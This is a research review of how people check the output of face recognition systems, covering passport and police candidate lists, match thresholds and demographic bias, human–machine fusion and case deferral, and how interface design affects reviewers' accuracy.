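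*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) modelled the check that Australian passport staff make to detect people applying under a second identity. Software from the German company Cognitec compared each applicant's photograph with a database of more than a million passport images and returned the eight most similar people. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier passport photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

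The 36 students in the first experiment answered correctly for 45% of the adult applicants, 41% of the adolescents and 39% of the children. The second experiment added two groups of passport staff and allowed 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

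Answering "absent" every time would have scored 50%. The passport officers chose the wrong face very often, but they were not guessing, since a random choice among the nine possible answers would be right only 11% of the time. Although they made an average of 60 such checks a day, they did no better than untrained people, and their accuracy was unrelated to how long they had worked in the passport office. Their individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

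The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces, but they overlooked the applicant as often as everyone else did. Picking fewer wrong faces is useful in a criminal investigation, where a person picked by mistake may become a suspect. However, only seven examiners took part, and the researchers could not tell whether training, talent or working alongside other specialists explained their results.

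Part of the difficulty came from ageing, since the adults' two photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average. But ageing cannot explain the errors on lists that did not include the applicant, which White and colleagues attribute to the lookalikes that the software found. They point to an earlier experiment in which people chose from ten faces that researchers had selected by hand, and made errors on about 30% of trials. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

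An unplanned comparison also suggests that a larger pool makes lists harder. Participants did slightly better on applicants who were not white (52%) than on those who were (48%). Most such studies find the opposite, since people usually find faces from other ethnic groups harder to match. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more white faces to search and could find closer lookalikes among them. White and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

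Algorithms have improved greatly since 2015. Edakoth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Clothier and colleagues, which found that newer algorithms can make human review harder, as the selection effect predicts. When the right person is in the database, a better algorithm is also more likely to put them at the top of the list. The reviewer then has less searching to do, and the main difficulty is recognising when the top face belongs to someone else.

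### How long the list is and how it looks

Agencies decide how many lookalikes to show the reviewer and in what form. Italian police use SARI Enterprise, a system that searches more than ten million images. It always returns 50 faces in order of similarity, each with a percentage, and never marks any of them as a match. The operator can view the faces four or eight at a time and open any of them beside the probe image.

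Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, reproduced this interface with 180 untrained people. Each participant completed ten trials, studying a face for five seconds and then looking for it in a list of 50. Half of the lists contained the face. The researchers showed the list as a grid of several faces, a column of four or one face at a time. They hid the similarity percentages, showed them, or showed them and told participants to ignore them.

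Participants did best with the grid, answering correctly 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the column and 57% for single faces. When the person was absent from the list, they picked out someone else 28% of the time with the grid, 41% with the column and 40% with single faces. The difference between the grid and the column was statistically significant, and SARI operators already choose between these two layouts each time they open a list.

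Research on eyewitnesses gave psychologists reason to expect the opposite. When witnesses pick a suspect from a police line-up, showing the faces together often leads to more false identifications than showing them one by one, because witnesses choose whoever looks most like their memory. Naser and colleagues suggest that their result differs because their participants were matching faces rather than remembering them. But the participants had to memorise the face at the start, although they could open it again beside any candidate. An operator who always has the probe image on screen might benefit less from the grid.

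The similarity percentages had no statistically significant overall effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence that they are harmless, because each combination of layout and instruction had only 20 participants and some of the differences were large. Among people who saw one face at a time, the rate of false identifications in lists without the right person was 24% with no percentages, 44% with them, and 52% when participants were told to ignore the percentages. The percentages had no such effect when the faces were shown in a grid. A larger experiment is needed to test whether the difference is real.

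Participants who saw single faces and had been told to ignore the percentages also opened more side-by-side comparisons, averaging 47 over the ten lists, against 27 when no percentages appeared. Across the whole experiment, people who made more comparisons were slightly less accurate. Naser and colleagues suspect that trying to ignore the percentages overloaded people and led them to use a poor strategy. But the correlation is weak, and people who were struggling may have checked more faces as a result.

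These lists were probably easier than real ones, because the researchers built them from a small collection of photographs and computer-generated faces instead of searching ten million police images. The participants were mostly young adults with no experience of the work. The results are better evidence of how the layouts compare than of how often an Italian police operator picks the wrong person.

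Naser and colleagues review two earlier studies by the same research team on how the length of a list affects accuracy, and the results conflict. In the first, people made false identifications at almost the same rate whether they compared the target with ten faces (23%) or with one (22%). In the second, the rate was 37% with ten faces and 15% with one, and people also found the right person less often in the longer list. If people had judged each of the ten faces separately, with a 15% chance of accepting each, they would have picked a wrong face about 80% of the time. The actual rate of 37% suggests that they chose the likeliest face and made a decision only about that one.

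If people work this way, most of the faces in a long list have little effect on whether the reviewer makes a mistake. Most mistakes would come from the closest lookalike, which appears in a short list too. Extra faces help only when the right person is further down the list, which is rare with good photographs. When the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm used for the Police National Database, the right face came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches and second in two more (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The test allowed lists of up to 200 faces, and almost everyone below second place was an innocent person who added nothing to the search.

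### Two reviewers for a national search

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test. They run about 25,000 facial searches a month. The trained operator passes a match to the investigating officer, who checks it again and considers the other evidence. Under official policy, the result is intelligence, and officers must look for corroboration before they act.

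Two checks should catch more errors than one, but how many more depends on whether they are independent. If the operator and the investigator each accepted 21% of lookalikes and judged them independently, about 4% would pass both checks. If the investigator always agreed with the operator, 21% would still pass. The real figure is likely to be between the two, because the investigator knows that a trained colleague has already confirmed the match. Volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment moved towards a verdict just as readily when they thought it came from a person as when they thought it came from a machine. The investigator also can't recover a correct match that the operator rejected, because the investigator never sees it.

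The share of confirmed matches that are wrong depends heavily on how often the person in the probe image is in the database. Suppose that reviewers look only at the top face and do as well as the untrained volunteers did on the hardest pairs, accepting 67% of right faces and 21% of lookalikes. Suppose also that the machine always ranks the right person first when they are in the database, and a lookalike first when they are not. If the person is in the database in half of 1,000 searches, reviewers confirm 335 right faces and 105 wrong ones, so about a quarter of the confirmed matches are wrong. If the person is there in only a tenth of the searches, reviewers confirm 67 right faces and 189 wrong ones, so nearly three quarters are wrong.

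Trained operators should beat these rates on clear images, and a threshold would remove many of the lookalikes before anyone saw them. The comparison still shows why a reviewer's accuracy in a test with equal numbers of right and wrong faces is a poor guide to the reliability of confirmed matches. In some forces the right face may seldom be available. Biometric Update's trade press report *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the low match rate in Scotland to poor photographs. It cites a review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and the police inspectorate, which found that a "sizeable portion" of custody images taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition.

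### Who appears in the list by mistake

False matches reach reviewers more often for some groups of people than for others. The National Physical Laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the software then in use for national searches. It searched photographs of 401 volunteers, mainly actors, extras and police cadets, against a database of about 180,000 custody images. The database contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women. The laboratory ran some searches for each volunteer with the person's own photograph in the database and some without.

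| Threshold | Right person found, per 1,000 searches for people in the database | Stranger returned, per 1,000 searches for absent people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 found another 7% of the people who were in the database. Lowering it again to 0.70 found less than 1% more, while the share of searches that returned a stranger rose twelvefold. The Home Office says only that the setting police use finds the right person in over 99% of searches. On these photographs, that implies a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

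The averages combine groups with very different rates. The next table gives the share of searches for absent people that returned someone, by the sex and ethnicity of the person in the probe image.

| Person in the probe image | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White woman | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Black man | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian woman | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian man | 5.3% | 38.6% |
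| Black woman | 9.9% | 71.6% |

At 0.8, the gap between white people and the other two ethnic groups was statistically significant, as was the gap between Black women and Black men. The overall difference between Asian and Black people was not significant. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

These percentages do not carry over directly to police searches. The real database is about a hundred times larger, which would raise the rates at the same threshold. It also contains a different mix of people. White men account for most arrests, so a probe image of a white man has far more potential lookalikes in the real database than in the test, which should narrow the relative gap.

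A false match in this kind of search can make someone in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so who police search for affects who is put at risk. The laboratory therefore reweighted its results to reflect arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9% of the wrong faces ranked first but about 1% of arrests. For Asian men the figures were 27% and 7%, and for white men 29% and 69%.

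Removing the threshold makes these shares more even by adding wrong faces from every group. The laboratory's figures imply that in 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, about 40 Black women and 470 white men would be ranked first with no threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the numbers fall to about 12 and 38. A threshold protects everyone, but white men most. An agency that looked only at the balance between groups could therefore choose the setting that exposes more innocent people in every group.

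### Can reviewers correct the imbalance?

The Home Office relies partly on human review in its response to these findings. In its summary, it says it is confident that training and established practice protect the public from the algorithm's bias. The National Physical Laboratory did not test this, as any correction by operators was outside the scope of its evaluation.

Reviewers can reduce the number of false matches without narrowing the relative gap between groups. If they rejected 79% of lookalikes from every group, the share of searches that end with a wrong face at a threshold of 0.8 would fall from 9.9% to about 2.1% for Black women, and from 0.1% to about 0.02% for white women. The rate for Black women would still be about a hundred times higher. To close the gap, reviewers would have to be much better at rejecting lookalikes from the groups that the algorithm confuses most. People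 usually find it harder to tell apart faces from other ethnic groups, which suggests that a mostly white workforce would be worse at rejecting these lookalikes.

A better setting or algorithm deals with the problem before it reaches the reviewer, but police forces may not welcome the result. The journalists Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully pressed to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Some of the missing suspects would have been the right people, as the test results at 0.90 illustrate. But removing false matches also reduces the number of names, and a force can't tell whether it has lost correct matches or false ones unless it knows which names were right.

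The tested software was also old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the current version was 5.9 and quotes Cognitec as saying upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it with the same volunteers and a database of the same size. The right face came first in all 3,513 searches. The lowest score for a right face was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051, so any threshold between those scores gave perfect results for every group. Outside that range, results again differed between groups. For example, at a strict threshold that found 95% of the people who were in the database, the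 software found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people.

With a threshold inside the gap and photographs like these, reviewers would see no false matches, and every rejection would be a mistake. The gap is unlikely to stay so wide in practice. A database a hundred times larger will contain strangers with higher scores, and a poor probe image will lower the score of the right face. The laboratory notes that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to base the settings on this and other evidence and to monitor the service in use.

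Police will still search with blurred images. Inspectors found that some users had uploaded blurred probe images or images containing several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). To find the right person from a blurred image, a force may have to lower the match threshold, which also returns strangers that a higher threshold would exclude. The operator must then tell the candidates apart using the same poor image that made the software unreliable.

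## Combining independent judgements and sharing out cases

A reviewer who sees the machine's verdict has to decide how far to trust it, and the experiments with labels suggest that most people do this badly. Two other arrangements remove that decision. In fusion, the person and the machine judge every pair separately, and a formula combines their judgements. In case sharing, a rule assigns each pair to either the machine or a person to decide alone.

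### How fusion works

In the version that Phillips and colleagues tested in 2025, the person looks at two photographs without seeing the machine's score. They give a rating from 1 (sure that the photographs show the same person) to 5 (sure that they show different people). The machine measures the distance between the two lists of numbers that describe the faces, so a small distance means that the faces are alike. Both scales run in the same direction but cover different ranges. A formula stretches or shrinks the distances to fit the human scale:

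rescaled score = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here *s* is the machine's distance for one pair, s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest distances in the whole test, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human ratings. The fused judgement is the average of the person's rating and the rescaled score.

The table shows three invented pairs from a test in which the distances run from 20 to 120.

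| Pair | Truth | Person's rating | Machine's distance | Rescaled score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same person | 3 | 45 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| B | Different people | 5 | 35 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| C | Different people | 2 | 85 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

The person rates pair C as more alike than pair A, which is the only true match. The machine makes the same mistake with pair B. Averaging their ratings puts all three pairs in the right order, with pair A the most alike. Averaging works because a rating expresses confidence as well as a verdict. The person was sure about pair B, and that outweighed the machine's low score. If both had answered only "same" or "different", their disagreement would have been a tie.

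### Why errors cancel

Fusion helps when the person and the machine make different mistakes. If a new beard misleads the person but not the machine, the machine's score moves the average closer to the right answer, but averaging does not help if the beard misleads both.

Signal detection theory gives the size of the gain. Suppose that both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, and let ρ be the correlation between the person's errors and the machine's. Then:

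fused d′ = (d′ of person + d′ of machine) / √(2(1 + ρ))

When the person and the machine are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the fused d′ is 1.41 times as high as either one's. There is no gain if they always make the same errors (ρ = 1). By the same formula, if errors are unrelated and the person's d′ is less than 41% of the machine's, averaging their judgements gives a worse result than using the machine alone. At a correlation of 0.5, that threshold rises to 73%.

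People and algorithms seem to work differently. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared super-recognisers, forensic examiners and neural networks, the kind of software behind modern face recognition, and found that they reached similar accuracy in strikingly different ways. For example, super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and leaned towards judging two faces to be the same person, while examiners were slow and leaned neither way. But the errors of people and algorithms are not fully independent, since people tend to do worse on pairs where an algorithm's result is less clear-cut. A study of forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), found that current models do not naturally make errors different enough from people's to guarantee a gain from combining the two, and that prompting the models to err differently had little effect.

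### Examiners and algorithms together

Researchers had combined human and machine judgements of faces by 2007. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to professionals. They gave 20 hard pairs of photographs to 57 forensic examiners, 30 staff trained to make faster, less rigorous comparisons, and 13 super-recognisers. They also tested 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students for comparison. Everyone except the students had three months to finish and could use image-editing tools.

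The forensic examiners had a median AUC of 0.93, and the students 0.68. Four algorithms built between 2015 and 2017 scored 0.68, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96. The researchers averaged each examiner's ratings with each algorithm's rescaled scores. With the best algorithm, the median AUC rose to a perfect 1.0, significantly higher than for two examiners combined. Adding either of the two middle algorithms improved accuracy about as much as adding a second examiner, and adding the weakest did not improve it.

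When an examiner's judgement was already combined with that of the best algorithm, adding a second algorithm from 2017 brought no further improvement. This fits the idea that combining judgements helps when their errors differ, because two algorithms of the same generation probably have much in common.

Fusion also reduced the number of confident mistakes, which matter most in court. Even alone, examiners were sure they were seeing the same person in only 0.9% of different-person pairs.

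### Partners of similar accuracy

Not every examiner gained from fusion. In the 2025 study, Phillips and colleagues examined who does, using ratings from all 184 participants in the 20-pair test and from an older test in which 73 people had 30 seconds to judge each of 84 pairs. The 73 were 27 forensic examiners, 32 students and 14 attendees of a facial identification meeting who had no training in the field. The researchers fused each person's ratings with an algorithm's and compared the accuracy of the result with that of the person or the algorithm alone, whichever was more accurate.

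The benefit of combining judgements shrank as the gap in accuracy grew. The correlation between benefit and gap was −0.90 in the 84-pair test and −0.85 in the 20-pair test. Phillips and colleagues call this the proximal accuracy rule, and conclude that people and machines should be combined only when their accuracy is similar. Earlier research had found the same for pairs of doctors diagnosing cancer.

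A person's accuracy can count as "similar" to the machine's even when the gap is fairly large. In the 84-pair test, the machine had an AUC of 0.947, and people improved on it if they were within 0.092, or at least 0.855. In the 20-pair test, the machine had an AUC of 0.958, and the gap could be as large as 0.188. Someone who is clearly less accurate than the machine can therefore still improve on its results, which is the study's most useful finding for an agency that wants to keep people involved.

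The researchers used these limits to build a system they call intelligent fusion. It averages the person's and the machine's answers when the gap is within the limit, and otherwise uses the machine's answer alone. The table gives the mean AUC of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone fused with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
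| Selective fusion | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Best possible pairs of people | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Random pairs of people | 0.946 | 0.874 |

In the 84-pair test, combining each person's judgements with the machine's raised the average score, but about a quarter of the pairings did worse than the machine alone, and the worst had an AUC of 0.874. In the 20-pair test, doing the same lowered the average below the machine's own score. Always averaging in a human opinion is therefore not a safe policy, even when the person hasn't seen the machine's answer.

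### How strong is the evidence?

Each test used one machine, which was more accurate than most of the participants, so the strong correlation mostly means that more accurate people make better partners. Nobody in the 84-pair test was far more accurate than the machine, so the study could not show whether a very accurate person does worse when paired with a weak machine.

Selective fusion's advantage comes partly from how the limit was chosen. The researchers tried a range of limits on each test and kept the one that gave the highest average on that same test. A limit near zero leaves every decision to the machine, and a very wide one fuses everyone, so the best limit could not score below either of these. The method also guarantees that nobody does worse than the machine, but largely by replacing the people who would. A fairer trial would set the limit with one group of people and photographs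 and test it on another.

An agency could not simply adopt one of the published limits, since one is twice the other. The stricter limit would exclude the judgement of a person whose AUC is 0.15 below the machine's, while the looser one would include it. The gap between person and machine also depends on the photographs. The same 2015 algorithm scored 0.947 on the 84 pairs but 0.68 on the 20 pairs, no better than a typical student. An agency therefore has to measure a reviewer's suitability as a partner on images like those the reviewer will see at work.

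The test was also very small, with 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs. AUC compares every same-person pair with every different-person pair, which makes 96 comparisons, so the best algorithm's AUC of 0.958 means it got 92 right. The researchers had chosen the pairs partly because older algorithms failed on them, so they may not resemble a typical caseload.

Rescaling is a practical problem because it depends on the most extreme pair in the batch. If the invented test above included one more pair, with a distance of 220, the rescaled scores for pairs A and C would fall to 1.5 and 2.3. Their averages would become 2.25 and 2.15, so pair C, the impostor pair, would be rated more alike than pair A, the true match. An agency that judges one traveller at a time would have to fix the scale in advance.

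AUC also leaves out the choice of a cut-off. The original averages in the example have a perfect AUC of 1.0, yet an agency that treated every pair with an average below 3 as a match would accept the impostor in pair C. It would need a cut-off between 2.5 and 2.8, and could find it only by testing cases with known answers. A system that must limit false matches to one in a million would need a huge number of these tests, more than any group of people could rate.

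### Two people instead of a machine

The best pairs of people did as well as selective fusion in the 84-pair test. But the researchers found those pairs by trying the possible combinations after they had everyone's answers, which an agency cannot do. Random pairs of people did no better than the machine in the 84-pair test and much worse in the 20-pair test.

A second person still helps when an agency has no suitable algorithm. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 people judge the same 80 pairs three times in one session. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after averaging each group's ratings.

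| Whose ratings | All pairs | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, once | 81.8 | 85.0 | 78.7 |
| One person, three times | 84.0 | 92.2 | 75.8 |
| Two people | 84.9 | 89.9 | 80.0 |
| Three people | 88.5 | 95.2 | 81.7 |

Averaging a person's own repeated answers helped a little, because people changed their minds on about a fifth of same-person pairs and a third of different-person pairs. Averaging answers from different people helped more. Ratings from two people had a correlation of 0.54, compared with about 0.7 for two sets of ratings from one person, so a colleague's opinion added more information than a second look. Spreading one person's three attempts over three weeks did not clearly increase the benefit of averaging them.

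Most of the gain was on same-person pairs. Three people together spotted only 3 percentage points more impostors than one person alone, partly because participants became more inclined to answer "same" as the session went on. In the three-week experiment, where this drift was smaller, the difference was 7.5 points. A police force that adds reviewers to protect innocent people should therefore check accuracy on different-person pairs separately.

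### When the machine is almost always right

The algorithms in the fusion studies date from 2015 to 2017, and current ones are far more accurate on good photographs. The mid-table algorithm described earlier has a d′ of about 7, and the untrained volunteers' d′ of 1.81 is 26% of that. By the formula above, plain averaging of the volunteers' judgements with the algorithm's would be less accurate than using the algorithm alone, even if their errors were completely unrelated. The fused d′ would be about 6.3, and at a false match rate of one in a million the system would miss about 6.5% of same-person pairs, compared with 1.08% for the algorithm alone.

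A weighted average could avoid this. The ideal formula from the experiments with labels weights each source in proportion to its sensitivity, so the machine's score would count nearly four times as much as the person's. The combined d′ would be about 7.3, and the share of missed matches would fall to about 0.6%. These estimates depend on the bell curves holding even for one-in-a-million events, which nobody has tested with human ratings. On these figures, people could still contribute something, but only if their ratings counted for much less than the machine's score and they rated every pair, including the 99% or so that the machine already gets right.

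Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, give more weight to judgements made with more confidence. This could give a reviewer more influence over the few cases they are sure about, but it would also give more influence to a reviewer who is confident and wrong.

Combining human and machine judgements can improve accuracy more when the machine is less accurate, as it may be with blurred footage. People are also less accurate with those images, so an agency would need to measure the accuracy of both on the same footage before deciding whether to average their judgements.

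### Referring the doubtful cases

Case sharing saves labour by using people only where they might make a difference. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, calls this learning to abstain. In the simpler form, the machine decides the clear cases and refers the rest to a person, as a passport gate does when it sends a traveller to an officer. In a more elaborate form, learning to defer, the machine also considers how well the available person is likely to do.

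For each pair, the rule compares two probabilities:

refer the pair if P(person is right) − c > P(machine is right)

The term *c* is the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify using the person's time. Suppose that *c* is 0.05 and a person judges a certain kind of pair correctly 75% of the time. Under the rule, the pair goes to the person if the machine has a 60% chance of being right, but not if it has a 72% chance. An agency that considers false matches worse than missed matches would compare the expected harm from each decision instead.

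Sharing out cases can work even when people are less accurate than the machine overall. For example, a machine might decide 900 of 1,000 pairs with 99.5% accuracy and refer the other 100, on which it would be right 70% of the time. If it decided all 1,000 alone, it would get about 966 right. Having people judge the referred pairs raises the total to about 976 if they are 80% accurate, but lowers it to about 961 if they are only 65% accurate. The agency therefore needs to know how well its staff do on the referred pairs, which are likely to be harder than those in an ordinary test.

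### Can the rule tell who is right?

The rule needs calibrated confidence, meaning that the machine is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%. An agency has to convert similarity scores into probabilities using cases with known answers and images like its own. If the machine's confidence is 95% on blurred images but it is right only 70% of the time, the rule will leave it with cases that a person would have judged better.

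As well as calibration, the rule for sharing out cases needs the machine's confidence to be lower on its errors than on its correct answers. A machine that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence on every pair is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which answers are wrong. Lookalikes are particularly difficult because a strong false match looks like a clear case and so never reaches a person.

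In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested several rules for sharing out cases between people and AI. The task was different: checking AI output for problems such as factual errors, deception and unsafe plans. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Groups of three people voting without help were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7%, so a rule that always chose correctly between them would have been right on 78.0%.

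The actual rules captured almost none of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. Calibrating the confidence scores better did not reliably make them better at picking out errors.

Face matching cases may be easier to divide between people and machines, since similarity scores separate right from wrong answers well on good photographs. But the possible gain is then small, because it cannot exceed the share of cases that the person gets right and the machine gets wrong. That share is at most 1% when the machine is 99% accurate. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and machines made many mistakes, because there is little to improve when either is nearly perfect.

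### The wider record of human–AI combinations

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, covering medicine, fake reviews, image classification and many other tasks. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
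|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The loss was concentrated in tasks where the AI was more accurate than people, as it now is on ordinary face comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments they discuss, an AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with help, which was still worse than the AI alone.

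In over 95% of the systems, people saw a machine's advice and then decided, so these results mainly apply to that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed a small average gain (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about case sharing and almost none about fusion.

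Later work mostly supports the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, draws on an almost entirely different and more recent set of experiments. It also found that humans and machines together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners, and that they did better when they divided the work. The size of the shortfall against the better partner is less certain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

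Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments in the original meta-analysis gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right. Results tended to be better in those conditions, but no study had directly compared feedback with no feedback, so something else could explain the difference.

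Berger and colleagues also sharply distinguish interaction from fusion, in which a formula combines independent judgements. They describe fusion's gains over either people or machines alone as well documented. In a large example from medicine, researchers combined over 40,000 human and machine diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, and mixed groups beat both doctors alone and AI systems alone, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. The proposed explanation, as in the studies of faces, is that people and machines make different errors.

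People who make the final decision can also outperform a machine that is more accurate than they are alone, if they correct more of its verdicts than they wrongly overturn. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives an equivalent condition, provided that whenever the person and the machine agree, the final decision is the answer they share.

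They checked this against seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the clinicians did not overrule it selectively enough to improve on it. For example, radiologists reading knee scans were 76% accurate alone, the AI was 80% accurate, and the radiologists' final decisions were 77% accurate. When they kept their own diagnosis against the AI's advice, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times.

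## Changing what reviewers see, when they see it and who they are

Reviewers in most of these experiments lost accuracy by overruling the machine in the wrong cases. An agency that wants a person to keep the final decision can try to help reviewers judge when to overrule the machine by changing the display, when the machine's result appears, or who does the reviewing. Researchers have tested most of these changes in face matching, and the gains so far are small.

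### What investigators ask for

Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, interviewed 12 criminal investigators at a UK agency about a planned AI tool for analysing crime data. The investigators cared about speed but put accuracy first. They wanted each output to come with a summary of the reasons for it and a confidence score. One would rather see a message that the result was uncertain than a doubtful answer. The investigators also expected to check the outputs themselves and to keep the option of deciding manually.

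The study recorded what investigators would like rather than what made them more accurate, and it was not about face matching. Face-matching experiments have tested several of the same ideas, with less encouraging results than the investigators might expect.

### Telling reviewers how accurate the machine is

A reviewer who knows how often the machine is right should be better able to judge how far to rely on it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested this in the first of three pre-registered experiments, for which they published their plans before collecting data. The 94 participants, recruited through German universities, judged 192 pairs of faces. They judged a quarter of the pairs without help and the rest with verdicts from an algorithm described as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy.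 All the verdicts in fact came from one freely available algorithm, which was right about 93% of the time.

Participants scored highest when they did not know the accuracy, but the differences between the three descriptions were not statistically significant. The 70% figure may have led people to reject more verdicts, both right and wrong, but the direct comparisons were too weak to confirm this. In a later paper, the same group wrote that participants adjusted their reliance to the stated figure, which is a firmer conclusion than these results support.

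Carragher and colleagues found a possible reason why such figures have so little effect. They told participants several times that the machine was 95% accurate, then asked them how well they expected to do with its help. The average answer was 81.5%, and 79% of participants expected to score below 95%, although they could have reached that level by copying every one of the machine's verdicts. An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

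### Showing a similarity score

A similarity score might provide that clue, because a score close to the threshold means the verdict could easily have gone the other way. In the third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, most of the wrong verdicts had scores near the threshold. The 75 participants judged 160 pairs and saw a percentage beside the verdict for half of them.

The percentages raised accuracy by 1.13 points, entirely because of pairs on which the machine's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, participants did slightly worse with the percentage than without it, though the difference was not significant. The percentages also made participants more certain of their answers. A confidence score like the one the investigators requested could therefore increase reliance on the machine without helping people spot its mistakes.

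Other studies of faces have found similar results. Ng's (2024) doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, tested whether dissimilarity scores would help people match their trust to the machine's reliability. When shown with wrong labels, the scores did not calibrate people's trust or affect their decisions.

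Showing reviewers only the score, without the label, may help somewhat. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave participants from London either the similarity score or the label from a system that made no errors on the test. Only 10% of the pairs showed different people. Participants were equally accurate with either display, but those who saw only the label leaned further towards "same" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. No participant was as accurate as the system.

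There is less evidence about giving reviewers reasons for the machine's decision. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Boyd and colleagues that used maps to highlight the parts of an image that had influenced the machine. In a task involving computer-generated faces, participants improved when they saw the machine's decision, but the maps brought no improvement.

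The request for an explicit "unsure" has better support. If the machine's errors cluster around the threshold, withholding the verdict there removes many of the labels that would mislead a reviewer. The students Fysh and Bindemann tested caught impostors more often when a pair was labelled "unresolved" than when it was wrongly labelled "same". But reviewers still have to judge the "unsure" pairs without help, and a lookalike with a high score would still receive a confident verdict.

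The mix of cases also affects reviewers' judgements, even when nobody tells them what it is. In the remaining experiment on display and context, 78 people judged blocks in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed different people. The proportion had no significant effect on accuracy, but participants were more inclined to answer "same" when different-person pairs were rare. The 5% block contained only two such pairs, one of which was shown with a wrong verdict, so the experiment could not measure how well people catch rare impostors.

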